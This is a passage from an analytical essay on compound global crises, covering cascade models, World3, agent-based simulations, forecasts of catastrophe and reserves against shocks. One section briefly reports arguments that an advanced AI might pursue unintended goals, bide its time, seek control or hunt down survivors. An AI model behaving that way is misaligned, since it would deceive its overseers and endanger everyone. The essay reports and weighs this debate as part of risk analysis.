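If harm is the number of systems that tip, the harm is 2 under the common stress but 1 and 0 under the two separate stresses, so the stresses compound. Without the link, system 2 would not tip under the common stress, because the pressure on it would be only 0.27.

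The result depends heavily on these numbers, which are not calibrated to anything. With a link of 0.05 instead of 0.07, the common stress tips only system 1. With a link of 0.08, stress on system 1 alone tips both systems, so adding stress to system 2 makes no difference to the total. The stresses compound only if the link is between about 0.053 and 0.076. A researcher who knew that two systems affected each other, but not how strongly, could not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

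Even if a cascade stops, it can leave the next system easier to tip. In a model of two linked systems, system 2 can withstand an extra pressure of about 0.145 before system 1 tips, but only 0.014 afterwards. Klose, Karle and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*, call this effect facilitated tipping. Their example is a chain of lakes, in which fertiliser makes the first lake murky and its water carries the change downstream. The later lakes can turn murky even though none has received enough fertiliser to do so on its own. A link can also have the opposite effect, so that one system's tipping makes another harder to tip.

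Researchers distinguish several patterns of cascade. In a domino cascade, one system tipping is enough to tip the next, as *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) explains. In a two-phase cascade, the next system tips only after the pressure rises further, which gives people time to intervene. In a joint cascade, both systems tip at almost the same time. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a system that tips may not start a cascade if the links between systems are weak, and the outcome can depend on which system tips first.

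In *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming* (2021), Wunderling, Donges and colleagues applied the same equation to the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest, and the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards. They gave each one a range of temperatures at which it might tip, such as 0.8–3.2°C of warming for Greenland. They then ran more than 3.5 million simulations with different values, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Tipping points* (2021).

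Overall, the links made the climate less stable. The ice sheets often started the cascades, and the Atlantic currents often passed them on. But one important link is protective. When meltwater from Greenland weakens the currents, they bring less heat to Greenland, which helps preserve its ice.

The strengths of the links come from a survey of experts published in 2009. The experts thought the loss of Greenland's ice would make a collapse of the currents up to ten times as likely, so the simulations used random values between 1 and 10 for this link. Wunderling and colleagues describe their model as a way to generate hypotheses, not projections. In PIK's *Tipping elements can destabilize each other, leading to climate domino effects*, one of them, Ricarda Winkelmann, calls the analysis conservative because it leaves out several interactions. That would follow if the missing interactions were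 mostly harmful, but some could be protective.

*The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (2025) points out that linked systems can change at vastly different speeds, which also makes cascades hard to model. In the climate simulations, the Amazon takes about 50 years to tip and Greenland takes 4,900. A short period of high pressure on a slow system may end before the system passes the point of no return. A model that included both a bank run and an ice sheet would have to track changes over hours as well as centuries.

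The equation is harder to apply to societies than to ice. Researchers can measure the thickness of an ice sheet and estimate the temperature at which it will melt. They have no equivalent measure of how close a government is to losing the public's trust, and trust may not have exactly two stable states, as the equation assumes. Without such measurements, researchers can use the equation to explore how social crises might compound, but not to predict whether they will.

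### World3 and its critics

System dynamics models follow stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and the flows that change them. The basic calculation is

stock next year = stock this year + inflows − outflows.

Population, for example, is a stock with births as an inflow and deaths as an outflow. The flows depend on other stocks, which creates feedback loops. The model takes the starting level of each stock and the rules for each flow, and produces curves showing how each stock changes over time.

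The best-known model of cascades between systems is World3, which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used for *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It links population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources for the world as a whole. In its standard run, industry uses up the best deposits first, so extracting the rest requires more and more machinery. Industry then has less left to replace worn-out factories, and its output falls. Farms and health services decline next, and eventually the population falls.

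Delays make the fall worse. If pollution harms crops 20 years after a factory releases it, harvests still look healthy while the damage builds up. The economy can then grow well past the level it can sustain, which Meadows and her colleagues call overshoot.

In the standard run, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to Resilience. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the model's inputs to fit recent data better. The recalibrated version still produces overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

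The newsletter essay *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* objects that the recalibrated model implied a large economic slump by 2025, and that vehicle production has not followed the model's curve for industrial output. Vehicles are only one product, but the wider economy has not slumped either, even with a war disrupting energy supplies. This counts against the model's timing, though a collapse might still come later. But if each recalibration moves the peak back a few years, no single year's data can prove the model wrong.

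A good fit with the past is also weak evidence for a future collapse. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared several World3 scenarios with world data. In the two that fitted best, growth stops within about a decade, but only one ends in collapse, while the other assumes rapid technological progress. The differences in fit were mostly small, because the scenarios' curves look similar until they reach their peaks. Simply extending past trends would also have matched much of the data, without predicting a collapse.

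The variables that cause the collapse in World3, non-renewable resources and persistent pollution, are also the hardest to check. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, note that the available data do not allow an easy assessment of the assumptions about them. Meadows, Randers and Meadows (2004), in *Limits to Growth*, concede that much of the relevant data is poor or incomplete and that scientists have not reached a consensus.

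Economists have criticised World3 since the 1970s for underestimating how people respond to scarcity. When a metal becomes expensive, companies look for new deposits, recycle more and switch to other materials. William Nordhaus argued in 1992 that continuing technological progress could outweigh the drag from scarce resources. The growth of shale oil supports the critics on energy. Defenders can answer that some World3 scenarios include better technology, and that new technology doesn't always arrive in time to prevent the damage.

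A more serious limit for studying compound crises is that World3 treats the world as one region, so it cannot show a crisis spreading from one country to another. It also has no banks, wars, export bans or AI. It can show how slow stresses weaken several systems together, but it leaves out most of the events that could trigger a crisis.

### Models made of separate decision-makers

In an agent-based model, each agent, such as a trader, company or government, follows its own rules and reacts to what the others do. The inputs are those rules, the agents' starting resources and their connections to each other. The output is the combined result of their actions, which may be something none of them intended.

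In an invented example, five countries each supply a fifth of the world's wheat exports, and a drought cuts every country's exports by 10%. Each government bans exports once world exports have fallen by a certain amount: 5% for country A, 25% for B, 45% for C, 60% for D and 80% for E. The drought alone prompts A to ban exports, which brings the total fall to 28%. B's ban then takes the fall to 46%, and C, D and E follow in turn until no country exports wheat. If A had waited for a fall of 15%, no country would have banned exports, and world exports would have fallen by only 10%.

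An average would hide this difference. Raising A's limit from 5% to 15% moves the average limit only from 43% to 45%, but it determines whether trade continues. An agent-based model can represent a single government with a low limit, whereas a model that treats the world as one unit cannot. For this reason, Gambhir, Albert and colleagues (2025), in *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis*, consider agent-based models potentially suitable for systemic risk.

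Researchers have built more realistic models of several markets. In finance, Stefan Thurner, Doyne Farmer and John Geanakoplos simulated funds that buy a share when it seems cheap. Large price falls were rare when the funds did not borrow, but borrowing led to forced sales that made crashes more common. Banks made the crashes worse by lowering their lending limits when prices became volatile, although each bank was trying to protect itself.

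Alison Heslin and colleagues simulated what would happen if the Dust Bowl, the American drought of the 1930s, struck today's wheat fields. Shortages spread through trade, and countries without drought used up part of their reserves. The results of such simulations depend on how governments are assumed to act when grain runs short, and a model based on their behaviour in calm years would miss the export bans of 2008 and 2022.

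Models of this kind can sometimes forecast well. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Anton Pichler and colleagues used a closely related model, in which industries rather than individual companies ran short of workers, customers and supplies. They predicted that British output would be 21.5% lower in the second quarter of 2020 than at the end of 2019, and the official estimate was 22.1%. But it helped greatly that they knew which businesses the government had closed, and nobody would have that information for a crisis that had not yet begun.

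The main weakness of these models is that many different rules can reproduce the same past events. A model might reproduce the 2008 crash because its banks panic, or because its banks obey strict lending rules. Both versions would fit the data, but they would support opposite conclusions about whether to relax the lending rules. Researchers can narrow the choice by studying how real people decide, or by testing each model on a crisis they did not use to build it.

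### When nobody can write the equations

Many links between systems, such as the effect of disinformation on disaster relief, have no accepted equation, so researchers rely on experts' judgement. The simplest method is an influence map like the World Economic Forum's. A prominent line on that map means only that many survey respondents thought of the same connection. Hundreds of people can think of the same weak link, especially if they have all just read about it in the news.

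A map of possible cascades is more useful if it helps people decide what to measure. Gambhir and colleagues describe SysRisk, a method developed for Britain's recovery from Covid-19. Specialists in politics, economics, technology, law and the environment trace chains from long-term causes to harm to people's health, then choose data that would show whether each chain is under way. If the early links in a chain appear year after year but the later ones never do, the experts have reason to remove a connection from the map.

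**Cross-impact analysis** turns such opinions into numbers. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in the 1960s to study how one future event would make others more or less likely. In a later version, cross-impact balances, experts score each influence, usually from −3 to +3. Suppose they decide that closed borders add 2 points to high food prices and a good harvest subtracts 1. High prices then score +1 when borders are closed and the harvest is good. A scenario that combines those two conditions with low prices is inconsistent, so the researchers discard it. The output is a short list of consistent scenarios. It includes no dates, and a consistent scenario can still be very unlikely.

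**Bayesian networks** use probabilities instead of scores. Each box has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. Suppose the yearly chance of food riots in a country is 2% in normal times, 5% in a drought and 4% during a wave of AI-generated rumours. If the two effects added, the chance with both would be 7%. If an expert enters 15% instead, the network will show drought and rumours compounding, but only because the expert assumed that they do.

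The tables also grow quickly, from four probabilities for a box with two yes-or-no causes to 1,024 for a box with ten. Ordinary Bayesian networks can't contain feedback loops, so a loop between unrest and inflation would need separate boxes for unrest and inflation in each month or year. But researchers can update the networks as evidence arrives and see which uncertain probability affects the result most.

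**Scenarios** are stories about how the future might develop. They can include details that equations leave out, such as a weak president or a company that controls most of a country's grain. Planners can use several scenarios to look for policies that would work reasonably well in all of them, without having to decide which future is most likely. Kasirzadeh's MISTER is one example. As with other scenarios, each added detail makes it easier to imagine but less probable, because more things have to happen.

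### A framework that combines the methods

Gambhir and colleagues conclude that no single method can cover a crisis in several systems. Detailed stories can't rank risks by size, and equations may leave out the cause that matters most. They are particularly concerned about the hawkmoth effect, in which a small error in the model itself leads to a large error in the forecast, as a small error in the starting data does in the better-known butterfly effect. For example, a model may omit a process that is negligible today but becomes dominant later. A model of electricity demand built in 2015 could have left out AI without any visible loss of accuracy for several years.

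Their framework, published in *Nature Communications*, is a procedure for choosing and combining methods. A team identifies who holds power and who is vulnerable in each system, maps the links between systems, and lists possible responses. It also writes storylines, simulates them where it can, looks for side effects of the responses, and revises its work as results come in. Teams can change the order or return to an earlier step.

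Gambhir and colleagues developed these steps by working backwards from the food and energy crises of 2008 and 2022. They chose these two systems partly because such crises are often closely related to financial crises, extreme weather and conflicts. The two systems are also linked, because in rich countries energy, including the energy used to make fertiliser and pesticides, can account for 40–50% of the costs that vary with the size of the crop.

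Comparing the food crises of 2008 and 2022 also shows why models should include responses. After 2008, governments and aid agencies improved their data on hunger but did not build lasting resilience. In 2022, over 60 million more people were in a food crisis than the year before. Donors gave about $12 billion for food aid, up from $3.5 billion in 2008, but this covered only 61% of what agencies had asked for, down from 92% in 2008. A model that included only the amount given would make the world look better prepared in 2022 than in 2008.

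The two crises can't serve as a test of the framework, because its authors used them to build it. They also compared it with eight other approaches on 11 requirements and gave it full marks on all 11. Several of them, including Homer-Dixon, Hoyer and Kemp, had already written about polycrisis, so the framework is not independent support for the idea.

Trials of the framework are under way. In Ghana's Volta River basin, officials, farmers, fishers and shopkeepers mapped how drought, floods, debt, pollution and food prices affect one another. They found that existing measures, such as drought-resistant seeds and subsidies, dealt with separate symptoms, and that there was too little data to measure how the risks interact. A need for more data was reported in all the trials, and a full assessment could take months or years. The framework can help people avoid overlooking important links, but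 they still need data to measure how strong those links are.

### Putting AI into the models

Some models already include AI, but they cover only part of the problem. Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated trading programs as agents in a model of one financial market, which excludes bank failures, food supply and war. GATE, which the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, links spending on computing power to automation and economic growth. It leaves out climate damage and conflict, and its long-term projections depend on automation that hasn't happened yet, so nobody can fully validate them.

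Chin covers a wider range of dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks, environmental damage, conflict between countries and loss of control over AI. He draws a flowchart for each, from the original hazard to the final harm. The charts help identify where someone could interrupt the chain, but Chin does not intend them as quantitative models. They don't give the strength or probability of each link, so a reader can't use them to calculate whether two dangers together would do more harm than the total each would do separately. Gambhir and colleagues mention AI as a future subject for their framework, but neither of their two cases involves it.

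Researchers could add AI to any of the four kinds of model, but they would have to decide what it changes. In the invented tipping example, AI might strengthen the link between the two systems from 0.05 to 0.07, and the common stress would then tip both systems instead of one. AI might instead give early warning that reduces the common stress from 0.05 to 0.03. The pressure on system 1 would then reach 0.38, just below the threshold, and neither system would tip. Both changes are plausible, and the equation can't show which is closer to the truth.

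The first useful tests would probably be small. Researchers could use a model to predict how much faster depositors withdraw money when AI assistants manage their savings, or how much an AI flood warning reduces deaths, and publish the prediction before the next bank run or flood. If the predictions were accurate, researchers could link the models with some confidence. Without such tests, a model of AI, war, climate and finance would have dozens of links whose strengths were guesses. In the two-system example, changing the strength of one link by 0.02 reversed the result.

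## How likely is a collapse of this kind?

None of the main forecasts of global catastrophe gives a probability that AI will combine with war, climate change or a financial crisis to cause a collapse. Forecasters have estimated the chance of a catastrophe from AI, from nuclear weapons and from all causes together. Multiplying these estimates would give the chance of several crises happening together only if the crises were independent, but the argument for compounding depends on one crisis affecting the chance of another.

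### How dependence changes a joint probability

Suppose that over one decade the probability of a global financial crisis is 0.25, that of a major war is 0.05 and that of a global harvest failure is 0.10. These numbers are invented. If the three are independent, the probability that all of them happen is

0.25 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00125, or 1 in 800.

Now suppose that a financial crisis raises the probability of war to 0.08, and that harvest failure has a probability of 0.25 once both have happened, perhaps because farmers can't get fuel and fertiliser. The probability becomes

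0.25 × 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

That is four times higher, although each crisis is as likely overall as before. The overall probabilities stay the same because the risks are lower in other decades. The probability of war is 0.04 in a decade without a financial crisis, and the probability of harvest failure is about 0.097 unless both other crises occur. Three specialists could each estimate the risk of one crisis correctly and still underestimate the joint risk by a factor of four.

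Dependence can also lower the joint risk. If a financial crisis left governments too poor to fight, and so cut the probability of war to 0.03, the joint probability would fall to 0.00075, assuming harvests were still independent.

Three crises in the same decade may also be years apart. If each began at a random time in the decade, all three would begin within two years of one another only about 10% of the time. When one crisis causes another, the two will usually come closer together, so dependence between crises affects when they happen as well as how many happen.

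The last factor is the probability of collapse once all three have happened. If it is 1%, the probability of collapse by this route is 1 in 20,000 per decade, rising to 1 in 400 if it is 50%. Nobody knows the true value, and this fiftyfold range matters far more than the fourfold effect of dependence. The nearest precedent may be 1929–1945, when a depression helped bring Hitler to power, a world war followed, and famines killed millions in Bengal, China and elsewhere. Most societies survived, but they faced no global harvest failure, and nuclear weapons appeared only at the end.

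A full estimate would also have to include collapses caused by only one or two of the crises, such as one in which a nuclear war ruins harvests.

### What forecasters have estimated

The largest attempt to put numbers on global catastrophe is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They discussed their reasons in teams and could win money for good forecasts and arguments. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median answers for 2100 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute:

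| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.4% | 3% |

In principle, the figures for any cause include compound catastrophes, but nobody asked the participants how much of the total came from combinations. Subtracting the figures for separate causes from the total doesn't give an estimate of that share. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 8%, one percentage point less than the 9% for any cause. But the organisers asked about the total separately, the pathogen figures come from a later survey, and medians for separate causes don't generally add up to the median for the total.

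The outcome also doesn't quite match societal collapse, because a society can lose its institutions and most of its economy without a tenth of humanity dying within five years.

There are other reasons not to rely heavily on these numbers. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The answer format can also greatly change the estimates. A reader of the Institute's announcement pointed out that when members of the public gave odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An Institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but he thought it would be weaker among tournament participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that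 four months of discussion barely moved either group towards the other.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This correlation between opinions shows that some people are more pessimistic than others, not that one disaster would make another more likely.

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 shorter-term questions were known, but they don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI's progress on four benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But across all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

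The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Perception Survey 2025-2026* (2026) asked respondents to score the severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7. Harm from AI ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk, according to the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). For the ten-year outlook, 19% of respondents chose "stormy", meaning that global catastrophic risks are looming. The survey's percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities of catastrophe, and the Forum says the report does not offer predictions.

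The Forum's map of links between risks can't provide probabilities like the 0.08 chance of war after a financial crisis in the invented example. Respondents chose which risks another risk was likely to trigger, but gave no probabilities.

Scientific reviews have been more cautious about estimating probabilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI's capabilities and dangers but gives no probability of a compound collapse. Its contributors include Kasirzadeh and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to be much less disruptive than Kasirzadeh does, so they were unlikely to agree on a single figure.

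*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), written for the American government, comes closer to the combined case. It concludes that AI amplifies existing dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and lists interactions among hazards as one of four things that will determine how the risks change. But it calls the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and finds little evidence or rigorous modelling to go on. It can estimate that the largest volcanic eruptions happen about once in 15,000 years because geologists can date the deposits left by past eruptions, but there is no similar record for AI.

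### How AI could matter without being the cause

If AI amplifies other dangers, its share of the risk won't show up in a count of catastrophes that AI causes directly. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a way to measure such indirect effects in *The Precipice* (2020), where he introduced the idea of an existential risk factor. A war between great powers would probably not destroy humanity by itself, but it would make nuclear attacks, engineered pandemics and reckless new weapons more likely. Ord measures a factor by how much of the total risk would disappear without it:

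contribution = risk as things stand − risk with the factor at its minimum.

He guessed that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight one another. He put the total risk at one in six, so by his estimates great-power war contributes more than one percentage point. He estimated the risk from nuclear war as a direct cause at only 0.1%. These figures are one man's judgement, but they show how a factor such as great-power war can add more risk by worsening other dangers than through its most obvious danger, nuclear war.

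The same subtraction works for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a global collapse this century is 3% as things stand and would be 2.5% if AI had no effect on other crises. AI would then add half a percentage point to the risk, even if every possible collapse began with a war or a failed harvest. Historians might be unable to tell whether a particular collapse would have happened without AI.

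AI could also reduce the risk. Ord calls something that lowers existential risk a security factor, and AI would be one if its forecasts, medicines and software repairs prevented more harm than its other uses caused.

The "minimum" is harder to define for AI than for war, where it is peace. A world without AI would have fewer cyberattacks but worse flood warnings. A world that kept the flood warnings and had better safeguards might be safer than both that world and the present one. People who disagree about whether AI is a risk factor may therefore be comparing the present with different alternatives.

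### Months, years and decades

AI changes over months, credit booms build up over years, and the climate warms over decades. A slow stress is already present when a faster crisis arrives. Once the world is 2°C warmer, for example, every later war or banking panic will happen in that climate. So the chance of warming and war happening together matters less than how much more damage the same war would do at 2°C than at 1.5°C.

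Because these risks develop at different speeds, some alarming combinations won't occur. Most projections of very severe warming are for later this century, when AI will be very different, so nobody will face the AI of 2026 and 4°C of warming at once. For the next ten years, the relevant combination is fast-changing AI, existing corporate and government debt, and a climate only slightly warmer than today's.

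Forecasts also go out of date at different speeds. The tournament's participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. They overestimated some climate technology, expecting machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, when the actual figure was 0.01 million.

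If that pattern continued, disruption from AI would come sooner than people had planned for and relief from climate stress would come later, so the disruption and the climate stress would overlap for longer. But carbon capture is one of the least mature climate technologies, so it would be wrong to assume that solar panels and batteries will disappoint in the same way.

Institutions also respond at different speeds. A bank can raise capital within months of a warning, while building a power line or reforming a health service can take a decade. AI could therefore raise the risk of collapse during the years when attackers and traders have adopted it and public services have not, then lower the risk once public services have caught up. A single probability for the whole century would not show that change.

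### Can institutions absorb AI?

People who expect compounding tend to assume that AI spreads quickly. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy group, argues that AI works across many fields at once and spreads rapidly among governments, companies and other groups, unlike nuclear weapons, which relatively few actors controlled. Its *Converging Risks* adds that the danger emerges from interactions between fields rather than from any single field. If so, AI could raise several of the probabilities in the invented example at once and strengthen the links between them.

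In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that AI will transform society quickly. They compare it with electricity, which factories took decades to use well because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. A new AI model can appear suddenly, but companies still have to build products with it, and people have to change how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, as in hospitals, which gives institutions time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect serious damage to jobs, equality and democracy, and note that their concerns partly resemble Kasirzadeh's, but they think such harms are unlikely to become existential.

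Much of the evidence so far fits their view. By late 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment, a large blackout or a banking crisis, and it had changed elections less than many people feared. Their argument is about how quickly people put AI to use, so AI's rapid progress on tests does not directly contradict it.

A better objection is that harmful uses may spread faster than helpful ones. A criminal gang can start using a new model within days, without a safety review. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can use AI too, but this is less true of a small water utility than of a large software company.

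Their argument also depends on institutions having money, staff and public trust to spare. A war, a debt crisis or a run of disasters uses these up, so AI that is a normal technology in ordinary times could become dangerous in a crisis. However, industrial countries kept adopting electricity and cars through two world wars and a depression, so institutions can evidently absorb a new technology under great strain, at least if it spreads over half a century.

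### Is takeover the larger danger?

Others think that compounding is a distraction from a bigger problem, which is that AI could kill everyone on its own. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like current methods, would end up with goals its makers did not intend and would kill everyone in pursuing them. Ord also attributes most of the risk to AI, which accounts for 10 percentage points of his total of about 17. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* that he had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%.

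Superforecasters in the tournament thought a catastrophe from nuclear weapons about twice as likely as one from AI (4% against 2.1%), but thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.4% against 0.07%). Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones. Alexander suggests this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. AI takeover therefore looks like the more serious concern for someone worried about extinction. It is less relevant to a collapse that people survive, which could come from war and hunger without any AI seeking power.

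Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely. AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, so an AI that killed them would cut off its own supply of hardware and power. It could do without people only if the entire supply chain were automated, and they would have many chances to intervene before then. Because attention and money are limited, the researchers would rather governments worked on surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

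AI depends on people today, which gives an ambitious AI a reason to wait or to keep people working but doesn't guarantee that it would never seek control. They make a stronger point when they accept that a flawed AI with no great intelligence could kill millions if someone connected it to nuclear weapons. That danger doesn't require a superintelligence, and it would be greater during a crisis.

The two dangers also overlap. Bales, for example, thinks an AI could take over more easily in a society that other harms had already weakened.

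### Double counting and claims nobody can test

If an AI error started a nuclear war, the deaths could count as both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one. The tournament's nuclear question also included deaths from a nuclear winter, so it would cover the resulting famine. Adding the separate risks together would therefore count the same deaths twice.

Ord's method has a related problem, which is that adding up the contributions of different factors can count the same risk twice. Suppose the risk of collapse is 2%, and every possible collapse needs both a major war and a failed harvest. Removing either factor would cut the risk to zero, so each contributes 2 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 4%, twice the actual risk. It is safer to list combinations that can't overlap, such as war only, harvest failure only and both, and add the risk of collapse from each.

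It is nearly impossible to test any of these probabilities directly. In the invented example, the chance that all three crises coincide in a decade is 0.5% if the crises are dependent and 0.125% if they are independent. The chance that they never coincide in a century is about 95% in the first case and 99% in the second, so a century without such a coincidence would hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates.

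Supporters of each main position can also explain away evidence against it. Someone who expects crises to compound can say after each recovery that society's resilience has not run out yet. Someone who expects institutions to cope can count every disaster short of collapse as a success. If an AI behaves well, people who fear a takeover can say that it is waiting for an opportunity.

Forecasters could make the disagreement easier to test by predicting the links between crises instead of the collapse itself. They might estimate the chance that a large economy bans food exports within a year, first in general and then assuming that AI shares have halved. Such events are common enough for researchers to score the answers within a few years. Conditional questions can also show what a forecast depends on. Superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had given a median forecast of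 0.225% in the tournament for extinction from AI by 2100. Asked in the survey to assume that AI able to fully replace human labour arrived by 2070, they gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100. The survey had no question about how that figure would change if such AI arrived during a war.

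## What would stop crises from spreading?

Governments and companies can prepare for linked crises without knowing how likely a collapse is. Before a shock, they can build up reserves and reduce the weaknesses that several systems share. During a shock, they can cut the connections that spread failure from one system to another. Afterwards, they can speed up repairs. Most of these measures cost money every year but help only in the rare years when something goes badly wrong.

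A reserve is worth keeping if

yearly cost < yearly chance of a shock × harm prevented when the shock comes.

Suppose a grain reserve costs $1 billion a year, and each year there is a 2% chance of a shortage in which it would prevent $40 billion of harm. The expected benefit is $0.8 billion a year, so the reserve costs more than it saves. But if the shortage would also set off a debt crisis, and the reserve would prevent another $20 billion of harm from that, the expected benefit rises to $1.2 billion. An agriculture ministry that counted only the harm to food supplies would reject the reserve, even though it would save more than it costs.

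### Different suppliers and models

If companies use different AI models, they will have more small failures and fewer large ones. Suppose ten banks rely on one model that has a 1% chance of failing in any month. All ten fail together about once in 100 months. If they split among three models with the same failure rate and unrelated faults, at least one model fails in about 3% of months, but all three fail together about once in a million months. The average number of failing banks stays the same, but some banks are nearly always working and can keep payments moving.

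Even with several AI suppliers, it is hard to guarantee that faults will be unrelated, because two models may have learned from similar data or run in the same data centre. Using several suppliers also means paying for more contracts, training and security. Still, Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for financial firms not to rely on a single provider of critical software.

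A bank can't tell from its own contracts how many of its rivals use the same supplier, so regulators have to check. Britain published rules in November 2024 for suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but they apply only to companies the Treasury names. The Treasury had named none by April 2026, according to Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). The EU named 19 companies under a similar law in November 2025, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

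### Spare capacity and reserves

Spare capacity is simple but expensive. In the earlier example of ten linked power stations, each could produce 100 megawatts, and the grid failed when it lost three. It would survive that loss if each station could produce 115 megawatts, but the owners would have to pay for 15% more capacity they rarely used. A company that buys spare equipment may lose customers to a cheaper rival, so regulators usually have to require spare capacity.

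The largest test of oil reserves began in March 2026, when the 32 members of the International Energy Agency agreed to release 400 million barrels after the war with Iran nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz. *Countries agree on historic release of crude reserves* (Ziady, 2026) reports that the near-closure was blocking about 20 million barrels of crude oil and fuel a day, so the release equalled 20 days of lost supply. Members had released about 330 million barrels by mid-October (Xinhua, *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels*, 2026). They still held about 1.1 billion barrels in emergency stocks (Fitzgerald, *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks*, 2026).

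Euronews (2026) reported in May that the price of one type of crude had peaked at $144 a barrel and fallen below $100 before rising again. By then members had released about 164 million barrels, or roughly 2.6 million a day. China helped more by cutting its imports by 4.6 million barrels a day between February and May. According to the IEA, it could do this partly because it had stored so much oil. The emergency release seems to have softened the shock and given exporters time to find other routes, but it could not make up for the loss of the strait.

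Food reserves work in a similar way. The world uses about 240 million tonnes of cereals a month, including animal feed. At $250 a tonne, an extra month's supply would cost $60 billion, before storage and spoilage. Governments would have to buy it in years of good harvests, since buying during a shortage would push prices up.

Using reserves to control prices permanently is riskier. Feed Planet's *Food and feed markets revisit the question of stability* (2026) describes a review of a century of international commodity agreements. The review found that short-term coordination can help in a crisis, but long-term price management has repeatedly failed. For example, the International Tin Council bought tin to keep the price up until the council ran out of money in 1985.

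### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the money its owners would lose before its depositors lost anything. More capital makes a bank safer but raises the cost of borrowing from it. *Literature review of optimal levels of bank capital* (Lilly, 2022) reports that an extra percentage point of capital raises lending rates by 0.05–0.08 percentage points and lowers national output by 0.01–0.05%. If a banking crisis costs half a year's output in total, the extra capital is worth even a 0.05% loss of output when it cuts the yearly chance of a crisis by more than 0.1 percentage points.

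The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) says that British banks made the 2008 recession worse by cutting their lending. In the pandemic they had more capital, and they kept lending to businesses and let households postpone mortgage payments. Governments also guaranteed many business loans in 2020, so the extra capital was not the only reason banks kept lending.

Banks are often reluctant to use their reserves of capital even in a crisis, because investors may take it as a sign of weakness. One answer is a capital requirement that the regulator raises in good times and lowers in bad ones. The Bank of England cut this "countercyclical" buffer to zero in 2020, which helped support lending. It is now 2% of banks' risk-weighted assets.

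The Bank has nevertheless been lowering its capital requirements overall. In December 2025 it cut its benchmark for the banking system from about 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets, partly because banks now hold safer assets. According to Takvim's *İngiltere Merkez Bankasından yapay zeka uyarısı! Küresel risk artıyor* (2026), in November 2026 it proposed cutting large banks' binding requirement by about half a percentage point, on the same day that it warned of several weaknesses causing trouble at once. The Bank says 13% is towards the lower end of the range that is best for growth. That may be enough for an ordinary recession, but it leaves less margin for an AI crash during an energy shock.

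### Trading halts

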